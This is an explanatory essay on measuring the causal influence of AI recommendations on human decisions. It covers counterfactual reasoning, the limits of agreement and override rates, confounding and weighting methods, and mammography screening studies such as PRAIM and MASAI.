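# Measuring how much AI recommendations influence human decisions: what records of AI-assisted work can show and why controlled experiments are needed

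## What it means for a recommendation to influence a decision

The influence of an AI recommendation on a human decision is the difference between what a person decides after seeing the recommendation and what the same person would have decided on the same case without it. The question of influence arises wherever software advises a person who makes the final decision. For example, radiologists read scans on which a program has outlined suspicious areas, and judges set bail with a computed risk score in the file. A hospital or court can record the recommendation and the decision, but not what the person would have decided without the recommendation, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring influence.

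*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions on the image and scores each from 0 to 100. The tool put three marks on one mammogram that three years of follow-up confirmed was normal. With those marks on the screen, two of the ten readers picked out a region for recall, meaning that they wanted the woman back for further tests. Six of the ten had done so in the round without AI, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Without the results from that first round, the AI would seem to have misled the two readers.

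So the marks may have caused neither of the two recalls. They may even have prevented a few others, perhaps because their low scores (35, 35 and 10) reassured the radiologists. To show that a flag caused a particular radiologist's recall, we need to know what that radiologist would have decided without it. Knowing that the recall followed the flag and matched it isn't enough.

### Two decisions, one of them missing

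Let A stand for the AI's recommendation on a case, with A = 1 for "recall" and A = 0 for "no recall". The unaided decision, D(0), is what a person would decide on the case without seeing the recommendation. The aided decision, D(1), is what the same person would decide on the same case after seeing it. If the two differ, the recommendation influenced the decision.

This notation is from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The number in brackets records whether the person sees a recommendation, not what the recommendation is. For example, D(1) = 0 means that a radiologist saw the AI's advice, whatever it was, and did not recall the patient. *Triage Score* (2026) also uses D(0) and D(1), with separate symbols for the provision of a recommendation and its content, since an experimenter can vary either.

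Only one of the two decisions, the one with the recommendation or the one without it, can be observed. A radiologist who reads a film with the AI's marks on it cannot, at the same moment, also read it without having seen them, so the decision she would have made without them is a counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He used a light switch as an example of how people feel they have got round it. Someone flicks the switch, sees the light come on, and concludes that the switch caused it. But they have seen the room at two different moments, and the conclusion holds only if nothing else that matters changed in between. Having radiologists read the same mammograms twice, once with AI and once without, relies on the same assumption. The assumption is less safe here because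 radiologists may remember a film, and a radiologist can disagree with her own verdict from six weeks earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

An effect is also always relative to some alternative, as Holland insists, and studies of AI advice differ in the alternative they use. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested grade presented as coming from an AI. Very experienced readers graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without AI for comparison. The results therefore show the effect of bad advice compared with good advice, but not how much the AI contributed to the 82.3%.

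### Four quantities in ten cases

If we knew both decisions for every case, we could measure influence by counting, though there would be several things to count. The ten mammograms below are fictitious, as they must be in any such table. In the table, 1 means recall and 0 means no recall.

| Case | Recommendation A | Unaided decision D(0) | Aided decision D(1) | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
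| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four different quantities all go by the name of influence or impact, and on these cases they give four different answers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the decision | share with D(1) = 1, minus share with D(0) = 1 | 40% − 40% = 0 |
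| Change in agreement with the AI | share with D(1) = A, minus share with D(0) = A | 70% − 50% = +20 points |
| Share of individual decisions changed | share with D(1) ≠ D(0) | 40% |
| Change in accuracy | share with D(1) correct, minus share with D(0) correct | 60% − 80% = −20 points |

The recommendation changed the decision in cases 1 to 4, adding two recalls and removing two, so the recall rate stayed the same. The same cancelling occurs in an example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), in which heart transplants change the fate of 12 out of 20 imaginary patients, killing six and saving six, for an average effect of zero.

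Agreement rose by less than the share of changed decisions because one change was away from the AI's recommendation. In case 4, the radiologist would have recalled the patient but decided not to after seeing that the AI also recommended recall. The normal mammogram in the British study, where recalls fell after the marks appeared, suggests that this can happen. Only the change in case 2 corrected a mistake. The radiologist gets eight cases right alone but six with the AI's recommendations, and the AI alone gets seven.

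The right measure of influence depends on what it will be used for. A manager staffing the follow-up clinic needs the average change in the decision, which in this example is no cause for concern. But that average doesn't capture the harm to the patient in case 3, whose cancer the radiologist would have caught without the AI's recommendation.

The quantities come apart in real data too. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and their coauthors let chance determine in which bail hearings a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores computed from age and criminal history, along with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. By the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give, the judge required cash bail in 238 of 943 cases without the recommendation (25.2%) and in 243 of 948 with it (25.6%). Anyone watching only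 the bail rate would conclude that the judge paid no attention. Yet agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, a difference of about 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. Agreement can't rise unless some decisions change, so on that estimate the recommendation altered at least one decision in 18, with changes towards bail and changes away from it nearly cancelling. The rate of wrong decisions did not move. (Estimating that rate takes some ingenuity, because nobody sees how a person would have behaved on release if the judge demanded bail.)

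### What is at stake for those who deploy AI advice

Organisations often keep a human in the process to catch the AI's mistakes. The value of that check depends on what the human does when the AI is wrong. At one extreme, D(1) equals A in every case, so the decisions are the same as if the AI had made them alone.

The British readers were some way from that extreme, but they did worse with AI on the cancers it had missed. Taib and colleagues found that on the 14 such cancers in the test set, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they recalled, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Consistent with this, eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these cancers less often when they had the AI. In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly raised suspicion, however, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The exact percentages should not be generalized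 far beyond this study, because the researchers deliberately packed the test set with AI errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also notes that the study used a single vendor's software and readers with little experience of using AI.

Automation bias is the usual name for giving an automated recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants. Five radiology societies warn in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that it can damage readers' ability to exercise oversight. It can occur even when AI improves overall performance. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI raised readers' performance from 68.9% to 90.0% on a measure of how well they told normal from abnormal findings, where guessing would score 50%. The same readers went along with 70% of the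 AI's misses and 76% of its false alarms. Because the AI was wrong in only 12% of cases, following it still improved their performance overall. But agreement between readers also rose from 26% to 72%. This is a concern when a second reader is supposed to catch what the first one missed, because two people who rely on the same software will tend to share its mistakes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI support improved their performance overall, but in 7% of consultations, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment they had made alone.

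If D(1) equals D(0) in every case, all four quantities are zero and the recommendation has had no effect, however accurate it may be. Ben-Michael and colleagues make this point in criticizing the practice of judging such systems by the accuracy of their output. But more influence does not always improve outcomes. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) build a formal model that assumes people follow a system more readily the better its record. Under that assumption, a better record improves outcomes where the prediction is right and worsens them where it is wrong. This is a plausible assumption, not a finding, and it implies that a recommendation's influence will change as users get to know the system.

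### Confounding and randomization

Nobody can observe both decisions on one case, so an analyst might instead compare cases decided with AI to cases decided without it. This comparison can mislead when the two groups of cases differ. Suppose the radiologist in the invented table opens the AI tool only for films that worry her, which are cases 2, 3, 5 and 10. She recalls three of these four patients (75%) and one of the six whose films she reads without the tool (17%). The 58-point difference cannot be read as the AI's effect, because she was already more worried about the films she used it on.

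The tool did not change how many of those four patients she recalled. She recalled three with it (cases 2, 5 and 10) and would have recalled three without it (cases 3, 5 and 10). The whole gap comes from which films she chose to use it on. Her worry is a confounder because it affects both whether she uses the AI and what she decides, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Confounding can also make an effect appear reversed. *Causal Inference* gives a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves the risk of death, but patients on aspirin die one and a half times as often as the rest because doctors prescribe it to the people most at risk.

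Randomization breaks the link between the radiologist's worry about a film and whether she sees the AI's recommendation. If a coin toss decides this for each film, chance alone determines which of the film's two possible decisions is missing, and worrying films turn up about equally often with and without AI. Luck could still produce a lopsided split among ten films, but this is very unlikely among thousands, so the recall rate for the films read with AI comes close to the rate that all the films would have had with AI.

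Assigning films by coin toss reveals only average effects. It can measure the average change in the decision, and the change in agreement if the software also computes a recommendation for the other films without showing it. If the correct answers become known, it can measure the change in accuracy. It cannot measure the share of individual decisions that changed, because no film is decided both with and without a visible recommendation. An experimenter with unlimited films like the ten above would see agreement rise by 20 points and could infer that at least 20% of decisions had changed, but could not tell that the true share was 40%.

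### Concurrent and sequential workflows

Whether D(0) can be observed also depends on when the recommendation appears. In a concurrent workflow, the person sees the case and the recommendation together and gives one answer, which is D(1). In a sequential workflow, the person records an answer first, then sees the recommendation and may revise. The first answer serves as D(0), so any revision can be observed directly. But the final answer may differ from the one the same person would have given with the recommendation present from the start, because people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it.

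According to Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, researchers more often study the sequential version because it exposes the influence of the advice. In many real applications people work concurrently, which is simpler and can save time. The records of such work contain only A and D(1). When the two match, as Tejeda and colleagues point out, the person may have taken the AI's advice or may have already agreed with it.

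## Why agreement and override rates do not measure influence

A hospital that uses an AI tool in a concurrent workflow has two entries for each case, the AI's output and the clinician's signed decision. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports that comparing the two is a fairly common way to monitor such tools because it is relatively easy. Some systems also store the time spent on the case, a log of what the user opened, or a usefulness rating. Regulators encourage this record-keeping. *Human review*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons.

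None of these entries is the unaided decision, which is why the agreement rate is ambiguous.

### One equation with three unknowns

Let q be the unaided agreement rate, meaning the share of cases in which the person's own decision, D(0), would match the recommendation. Let s be the switch rate, the chance that she moves to the AI's answer when her own differs. Let t be the chance that she moves away from the AI's answer when her own matches it. Her final decision can match the recommendation because her own answer matched and she kept it, which happens in a share q(1 − t) of cases, or because her own answer differed and she switched, which happens in a share (1 − q)s. So:

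observed agreement = q(1 − t) + (1 − q)s

The radiologist's own decision matched the recommendation in five of the ten invented mammograms, so q = 0.5. She switched to the AI's answer in three of the other five (s = 0.6) and abandoned her own answer in one of the five that matched (t = 0.2). The formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, the 70% agreement in the table, which is the only one of these figures a hospital would have.

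That is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose that nobody ever moves away from a matching answer, so t = 0. Two unknowns remain, and an agreement rate of 90% still fits very different situations:

| Unaided agreement q | Switch rate s | Observed agreement | Decisions the AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% | 0 in 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% | 10 in 100 |
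| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% | 40 in 100 |

In the top row, the hospital could switch the software off without changing any decisions. In the bottom row, users give up their own view in four out of five disagreements with the software. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because it only makes the 90% figure more precise.

Allowing t to be above zero widens the range further. The same 90% agreement rate could occur if users would have agreed with the AI in every case on their own, but seeing its advice put them off in one case out of ten. The AI would then have lowered agreement by 10 points. The rate could also occur if users would never have agreed on their own, in which case the AI raised agreement by 90 points.

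The equation becomes useful once q is known. Tejeda and colleagues assume t = 0 in their statistical model of advice-taking, but they still need some unaided answers to fit it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes q from a control group that worked without AI. With t = 0, the switch rate is the observed agreement minus q, divided by 1 − q, which is the increase in agreement as a share of the largest possible increase. If agreement is 90% and q = 0.8, the switch rate is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Worryingly, the paper sets the rate to zero for any case where people with the AI agreed with it less often than the control group did. Chance differences between the two groups can be positive or negative, so replacing the negative ones with zero can produce a positive average even when the advice influences nobody.

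In practice q can be large. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched 69.9% of the recommendations that the judge never saw. q also varies between users, so agreement rates can rank them wrongly by how much the AI influences them. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. Consultants had the highest agreement with the AI, 84.1%, but their accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Senior residents had the lowest agreement, 81.3%, and the largest gain, 4.3 points. The differences in agreement are small, and accuracy is only one of the things that AI can change. Still, a simple explanation for the pattern is that consultants read mammograms better, so they more often reach a good AI's answer by themselves.

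The same problem arises when researchers compare kinds of advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) showed people the predictions of several AIs and found that people agreed with the AIs more often when the AIs were unanimous, which the paper interprets as overreliance. But if AIs tend to be unanimous on easy cases, people would agree with them more on those cases even without seeing the predictions. The study also collected people's first answers and found that they switched more often when the AIs were unanimous, which is better evidence that the AIs influenced them. Whether that influence amounts to overreliance depends on how often the unanimous AIs were right.

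### The override rate is the same number

If every case comes with a recommendation, the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, or (1 − q)(1 − s) + qt. An override rate of 10% therefore fits all three rows of the table above, from users whom the AI never influences to users who usually switch to its recommendation when they disagree with it.

Many logs contain less than this, because they record only what clinicians did with alerts. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes how clinicians tend to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. A log of overridden alerts would have no entry for the woman in case 3 of the invented mammograms, whose cancer the radiologist missed after the AI recommended no recall.

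Regulators nevertheless use override rates as evidence about oversight. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists "override frequency" as a possible performance indicator for human oversight. The checklist also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention is deficient and should not be in production. It is therefore hard to tell whether a high override frequency is a good sign, since it could reflect alert staff or bad software. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends tracking rejection and correction rates, but it warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight and says auditors should also review individual cases.

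Two reviewers can have the same override rate and opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 100 of them, a rate of 10%. The first reviewer overrides exactly the 100 wrong recommendations and leaves no errors. The second picks at random and, on average, corrects 10 errors and introduces 90 new ones, which leaves 180 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone. EDPS (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and the second reviewer does not meet that definition.

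Given the correct answers, an auditor could tell these two reviewers apart from the log alone. The auditor can measure how much each reviewer improves on the AI by comparing the reviewer's final decisions with the AI's recorded recommendations. But to measure how much the AI changed a reviewer's decisions, the auditor would need to know what the reviewer would have decided without it. The log doesn't show whether the perfect reviewer worked out the other 900 answers herself or copied them from the AI.

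Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can override it and stay alert to automation bias. For many such systems, this obligation applies from December 2027, after a postponement that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes. An override log could help show that people override the system, but not that they are free of automation bias.

### Agreement with wrong recommendations

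Counting agreement only in cases where the AI was wrong doesn't measure influence either, because someone who was already wrong before seeing the advice is counted the same as someone who gave up a correct answer because of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, about ten of which counted any final decision that follows wrong advice as over-reliance. Twenty of the 22 collected a first answer, so they could have separated these two groups. A hospital with a concurrent workflow can't do so, because clinicians see the advice from the start and there is no first answer to record.

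People and AI systems often make the same errors from the same evidence, so agreement between them does not show influence. A tumour that barely shows on the film, for example, is hard for both to detect. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that the decisions of real AI systems correlate with human ones, and that many laboratory studies leave this out by using simulated AIs. If there are only two possible answers, anyone who errs on a case that the AI got wrong has given the same answer as the AI.

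Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and its users repeat 60 of them. A manager might report automation bias in 60% of cases. But if the users would have made 40 of the errors without the AI, and still made all 40 after seeing its advice, then the AI caused only 20 and the manager's figure is three times too high. The users would have got the other 60 cases right on their own, so the rate at which they switched from right to wrong is 20 out of 60, or one in three. If they would instead have made 70 of the errors on their own, they made 10 fewer after seeing the wrong advice.

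That last possibility occurred in the British mammography study. With AI, the readers repeated about 61% of the AI's misses and about 61% of its false alarms, so the two kinds of error look equally influential in records of the AI-assisted readings alone. In the round without AI, however, the same readers had missed 29% of the cancers the AI missed and wrongly recalled 79% of the false-alarm cases.

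Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured acceptance without such a baseline in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They showed 59 nurses and nine physicians short fictional cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation to accept or reject. Participants accepted 374 of 748 deliberately wrong recommendations (50%), although on average they had rated these as less trustworthy than the correct ones. The researchers write that this "supports prior concerns about automation bias".

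It supports them only weakly, because nobody diagnosed the cases without the AI. The participants were mostly nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses on their own, and some might have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. If that would have happened in 20% of cases, the switch rate would be 30 out of 80, or about 38%. Some participants might also have guessed. A participant with no opinion who picks "accept" or "reject" at random will accept half of the wrong recommendations. Guessing can't explain all the results, since participants accepted about 84% of the correct recommendations, but it could account for part of the 50%. Whatever the cause, the study does establish that human review let half of the wrong recommendations through in this test.

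In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had students answer reasoning questions, consult ChatGPT, and answer again. The first answers provide a baseline, but Ren's main measures don't use it. Ren defines "behavioral reliance" as the share of final answers that match ChatGPT's recommendation, and counts every match with a wrong recommendation as acceptance of incorrect advice. This includes students who chose a wrong option before consulting ChatGPT and kept it after ChatGPT recommended the same one. Ren also coded revisions towards ChatGPT's answer, which come much closer to measuring influence.

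Researchers tried to separate the two sources of error in a randomised study of 40 clinicians, who diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that the researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias, so more than half had some other cause.

### Time, clicks and self-reports

Organisations can try to make up for the limits of agreement rates with other data, such as time on task, but this helps mainly when the time is very short. If a reviewer approves a 20-page file in three seconds, she hasn't read it. But a fairly quick decision may reflect deference or an easy case, and a slow one may reflect careful checking, a hard case or an interruption. In a study by Goh and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms faster with AI, particularly normal or benign ones, without losing accuracy. Even the three-second approval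 doesn't show whether the AI changed the decision, because the reviewer might also have approved the file after reading it.

Click records can establish more than agreement and override rates can. If the timestamps show that a radiologist signed her report before opening the AI's output, the output cannot have influenced that report. Logs can also show decisions for which the AI's output was the only real basis. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who sees candidates scored red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button.

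That evidence is good for the ICO's legal purpose of deciding whether a human really took part, but it doesn't establish D(0). If 400 people apply for ten jobs, the manager would have rejected nearly all of them even without scores. The scores may have changed which ten got through, and the log of clicks doesn't show which ten the manager would have chosen without them.

Usefulness ratings measure influence even less directly. According to *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, clinicians may accept an AI as supportive when it confirms what they already thought, but hesitate to defer to it when it conflicts with their own assessment. Such users could rate the tool highly for cases in which it didn't change their decisions. The ratings are better for finding out whether people will keep using the tool and what annoys them about it.

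Some studies ask people whether the AI changed their mind. Ren's questionnaire includes the item "I would probably have answered differently without the AI advice", which is close to a definition of influence. But to respond, users have to report a decision they never made. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may find it obvious and sincerely believe she would have reached it alone.

There is little evidence on how accurate people's reports of their own reliance on AI are, partly because researchers tend to check them against agreement with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their own reliance and their tendency to follow the AI, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. The paper also reports negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.35, within the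 individual explanation conditions. These are hard to reconcile with the overall figure and give little reason to trust self-reports.

A self-report that doesn't match the agreement rate is not necessarily wrong. Ren scores students' awareness by how closely their perceived reliance tracks their agreement with ChatGPT. A student who had already chosen the same answers as ChatGPT on her own, and truthfully reports that it did not influence her, would tend to score as underestimating her reliance. Self-reports are still useful for learning how people think they use a system, and a user who volunteers that the AI caught something she had missed identifies a case worth examining.

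### What the records are good for

Agreement rates are easy to compute and cover every case, so they work well for detecting changes. If agreement with a tool jumps from 85% to 92% in a month, the software, the mix of patients or the willingness of staff to follow its recommendations may have changed, and someone should find out which.

Individual disagreements can also reveal errors by the AI or the human. One multi-reader study, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, counted 86 instances in which five or more radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, and about two-thirds of the AI's errors in those instances were missed fractures, so the developer can see what to fix. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used CT scans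 to check 11 cases in which the AI had flagged rib fractures that the radiology report did not mention. Reviewing only disagreements can't find errors that the human and the AI share, so an auditor should sample some agreements too.

Extreme rates are more informative than middling ones. Every switch to the AI's answer counts as an agreement, so the rate of switching can't exceed the agreement rate. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, radiologists' reports matched the AI's output in only 104 of 650 scans (16%), so the AI can have led radiologists to adopt its full output in at most 16% of scans. A match required the same presence, number, size and location of nodules, so the AI may still have drawn attention to a nodule that the radiologist then measured differently. But the record does rule out wholesale copying. The radiologists also seem to have had good reason to differ, because a specialist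 who reviewed the discrepancies sided with the original report in all but two scans.

A reviewer who always agrees with an AI known to make mistakes is not catching any of them, whether she copies the AI or makes the same mistakes on her own. Near-total agreement with a very accurate AI is weaker evidence of a problem. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition means that careful reviewers are not flagged just for agreeing with an AI that is usually right.

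An organisation has to get some decisions from such a reviewer without the AI to learn what she would decide alone. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing operators without the system's support, as well as tracking how often they override it. Those tests would give an estimate of q if they used comparable cases.

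## Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not

Many organisations let staff choose whether to consult an AI, so after a few months they have records of some decisions made with it and others made without it. The decisions made without AI do not reliably show what staff would have decided on their own in the cases where they used it.

The radiologist who opened the AI only for films that worried her showed how misleading it can be to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not. Other users may open it to get through easy films quickly. Less skilled readers may rely on it more, and they would make more mistakes than their colleagues with or without it. A reader who has fallen behind may turn to it when she is most likely to miss something. First impressions are the hardest reason to account for. If a radiologist opens the AI only when she already suspects cancer,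 something close to her unaided decision determines whether she uses it, and logs rarely capture that decision. The comparison is safer when an accident or a fixed rule, rather than the users' own choice, determines who has the AI.

### An AI with no effect that appears to help

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 films, half of them easy and half hard. She gets 95% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones right, with or without the AI. She uses the AI for 400 of the easy films and 100 of the hard ones.

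| Films | Read with AI | Correct | Read without AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 380 (95%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Hard | 100 | 75 (75%) | 400 | 300 (75%) |
| All | 500 | 455 (91%) | 500 | 395 (79%) |

The AI appears to add 12 points of accuracy, all of which come from her choice of films.

If the records show which films were easy, an analyst can correct for this. Matching compares easy films with easy films and hard films with hard films, and in both comparisons the gap between films read with and without AI is zero. Weighting gets the same result by counting some films more than others. The analyst estimates each film's propensity score, which is the probability that the radiologist would open the AI for it (0.8 for an easy film and 0.2 for a hard one). Inverse probability weighting gives each film a weight of one divided by the probability that it was read the way it was,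 with or without AI. The 400 easy films read with AI count 1.25 times each and the 100 hard ones count five times each, so each group counts as 500 films. The same is true of the easy and hard films read without AI.

Inverse weighting can go wrong when some probabilities are tiny, because a film that was read with AI despite having only a 1% chance of it would count 100 times. Overlap weighting avoids this by weighting each film by the probability that it would have been in the other group. Among the films read with AI, each easy film then counts as 0.2 and each hard film as 0.8, giving weighted totals of 80 easy and 80 hard. The films read without AI have the same totals, and weighted accuracy is 85% in both groups.

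All of this depends on the records including each film's difficulty. Suppose they contain only a rough label, "easy" or "hard", that is right for 80% of films whether or not she used the AI. Comparing films with the same label still leaves a gap of 8.8 points. This adjustment removes only about a quarter of the error, and an analyst cannot detect the rest from the data.

### PRAIM: free choice in German breast screening

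*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, and if either suspected cancer, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI support from the company Vara.

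An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists submitted the report in Vara's viewer. After a few exclusions, the AI group had 260,739 women and the comparison group had 201,079. In 59% of the AI-supported examinations, only one radiologist used the AI. The researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled women at about the same rate in both groups.

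Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. It also showed an alert, called the "safety net", when a radiologist dismissed one of the most suspicious 1.5%.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose a viewer. Feedback sessions during data collection showed that some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus conferences run more smoothly when everyone has marked up the images in the same software. By the published counts, radiologists used Vara's viewer for 59% of the examinations tagged normal and 53% of the others, so the comparison group had more cancers to find from the start.

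In an illustration by Eisemann and colleagues, a seemingly small gap in uptake, 61.7% against 66.8%, is enough to make the measured detection rates differ by 13.6% even if the AI has no effect.

The researchers therefore changed their analysis plan. They tried several methods on simulated data and chose overlap weighting, with propensity scores based on two confounders. One was the AI's tag, a stand-in for whether the woman had cancer. The other was the "reader set", the two or three radiologists who read the examination, since some sets hardly ever used the AI and others usually did.

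These choices matter a great deal to the results:

| Comparison | Cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Difference | Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 6.4 and 6.0 | +8% | 44.5 and 38.4 | +16% |
| Evened out on the "normal" tag | 6.9 and 5.6 | +23% | 46.6 and 36.4 | +28% |
| Weighted on tag and reader set | 6.7 and 5.7 | +17.6% | 37.4 and 38.3 | −2.5% |

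The bottom row is the published result. The middle row is calculated from the published counts by averaging the rates for tagged and untagged examinations, weighted by their proportions in the whole study. Adjusting for reader sets as well turns a 28% increase in recalls into a slight decrease, which suggests that the radiologists who recalled more women also used the AI more. Overlap weighting gives more weight to reader sets that used both kinds of software, so this step also changes the mix of examinations. When adjusting for recorded confounders changes the result this much, it is reasonable to worry about unrecorded ones.

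The public PRAIM dataset has 21 columns, but none shows how busy a radiologist was or what she thought of the images before choosing her software. The AI's tag is also rough, like the one in the invented example, and puts a faintly odd film and an obvious tumour in the same category. If radiologists moved the most worrying films to their old software, the comparison group still had more cancers after weighting, and the study understates the benefit of AI. This seems more likely, given the reasons that radiologists gave for switching. But the study could also overstate the benefit, for example if radiologists used familiar software when rushed and missed more cancers as a result.

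When Eisemann and colleagues added the woman's age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist to the weighting, the estimate stayed at 17.6%. In a placebo analysis, which should show no effect, they got 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%) and concluded that there was no residual confounding. That conclusion is too strong, because the placebo analysis keeps all of the model's assumptions and so can't detect a confounder that the model leaves out. Vara funded the study, helped to design it and write it up, and employed three of its authors, although the researchers published their data and code.

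The comparison group creates another problem for measuring influence. A radiologist who noticed that an examination had no "normal" tag before opening it in her old software already knew part of the AI's output. Her decision therefore isn't quite D(0), even though it counts as one made without AI.

The best evidence of influence in PRAIM comes from the safety net, because its alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which makes the estimate of one extra cancer per 1,000 more believable.

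### MASAI: a randomized trial of a different workflow

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by radiologists with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Slightly fewer cancers came to light between screening rounds with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance. Because the assignment was random, radiologists' preferences about when to use AI can't explain the gain in sensitivity.

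Eisemann and colleagues describe their PRAIM results as in line with MASAI's interim finding of 20% more cancers detected, but MASAI does not confirm PRAIM because the two studies tested different workflows. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in MASAI, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. In PRAIM, every examination had two readers. A direct test of PRAIM would randomize which viewer German radiologists use for each examination, and could well produce a different result from MASAI.

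Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, also warn that studies that give AI different roles measure different quantities. Their review rates the certainty of MASAI's evidence as moderate and that of PRAIM and four other non-randomized studies as very low. They also argue that the non-randomized studies report larger gains, as confounding would produce, but the results offer little support for this. Together, the non-randomized studies show a 22% increase in cancer detection, while MASAI alone found 29% (6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0). The randomized estimate is lower only when the review pools MASAI with two prospective studies of other designs, which gives 13%, a figure the review advises against using.

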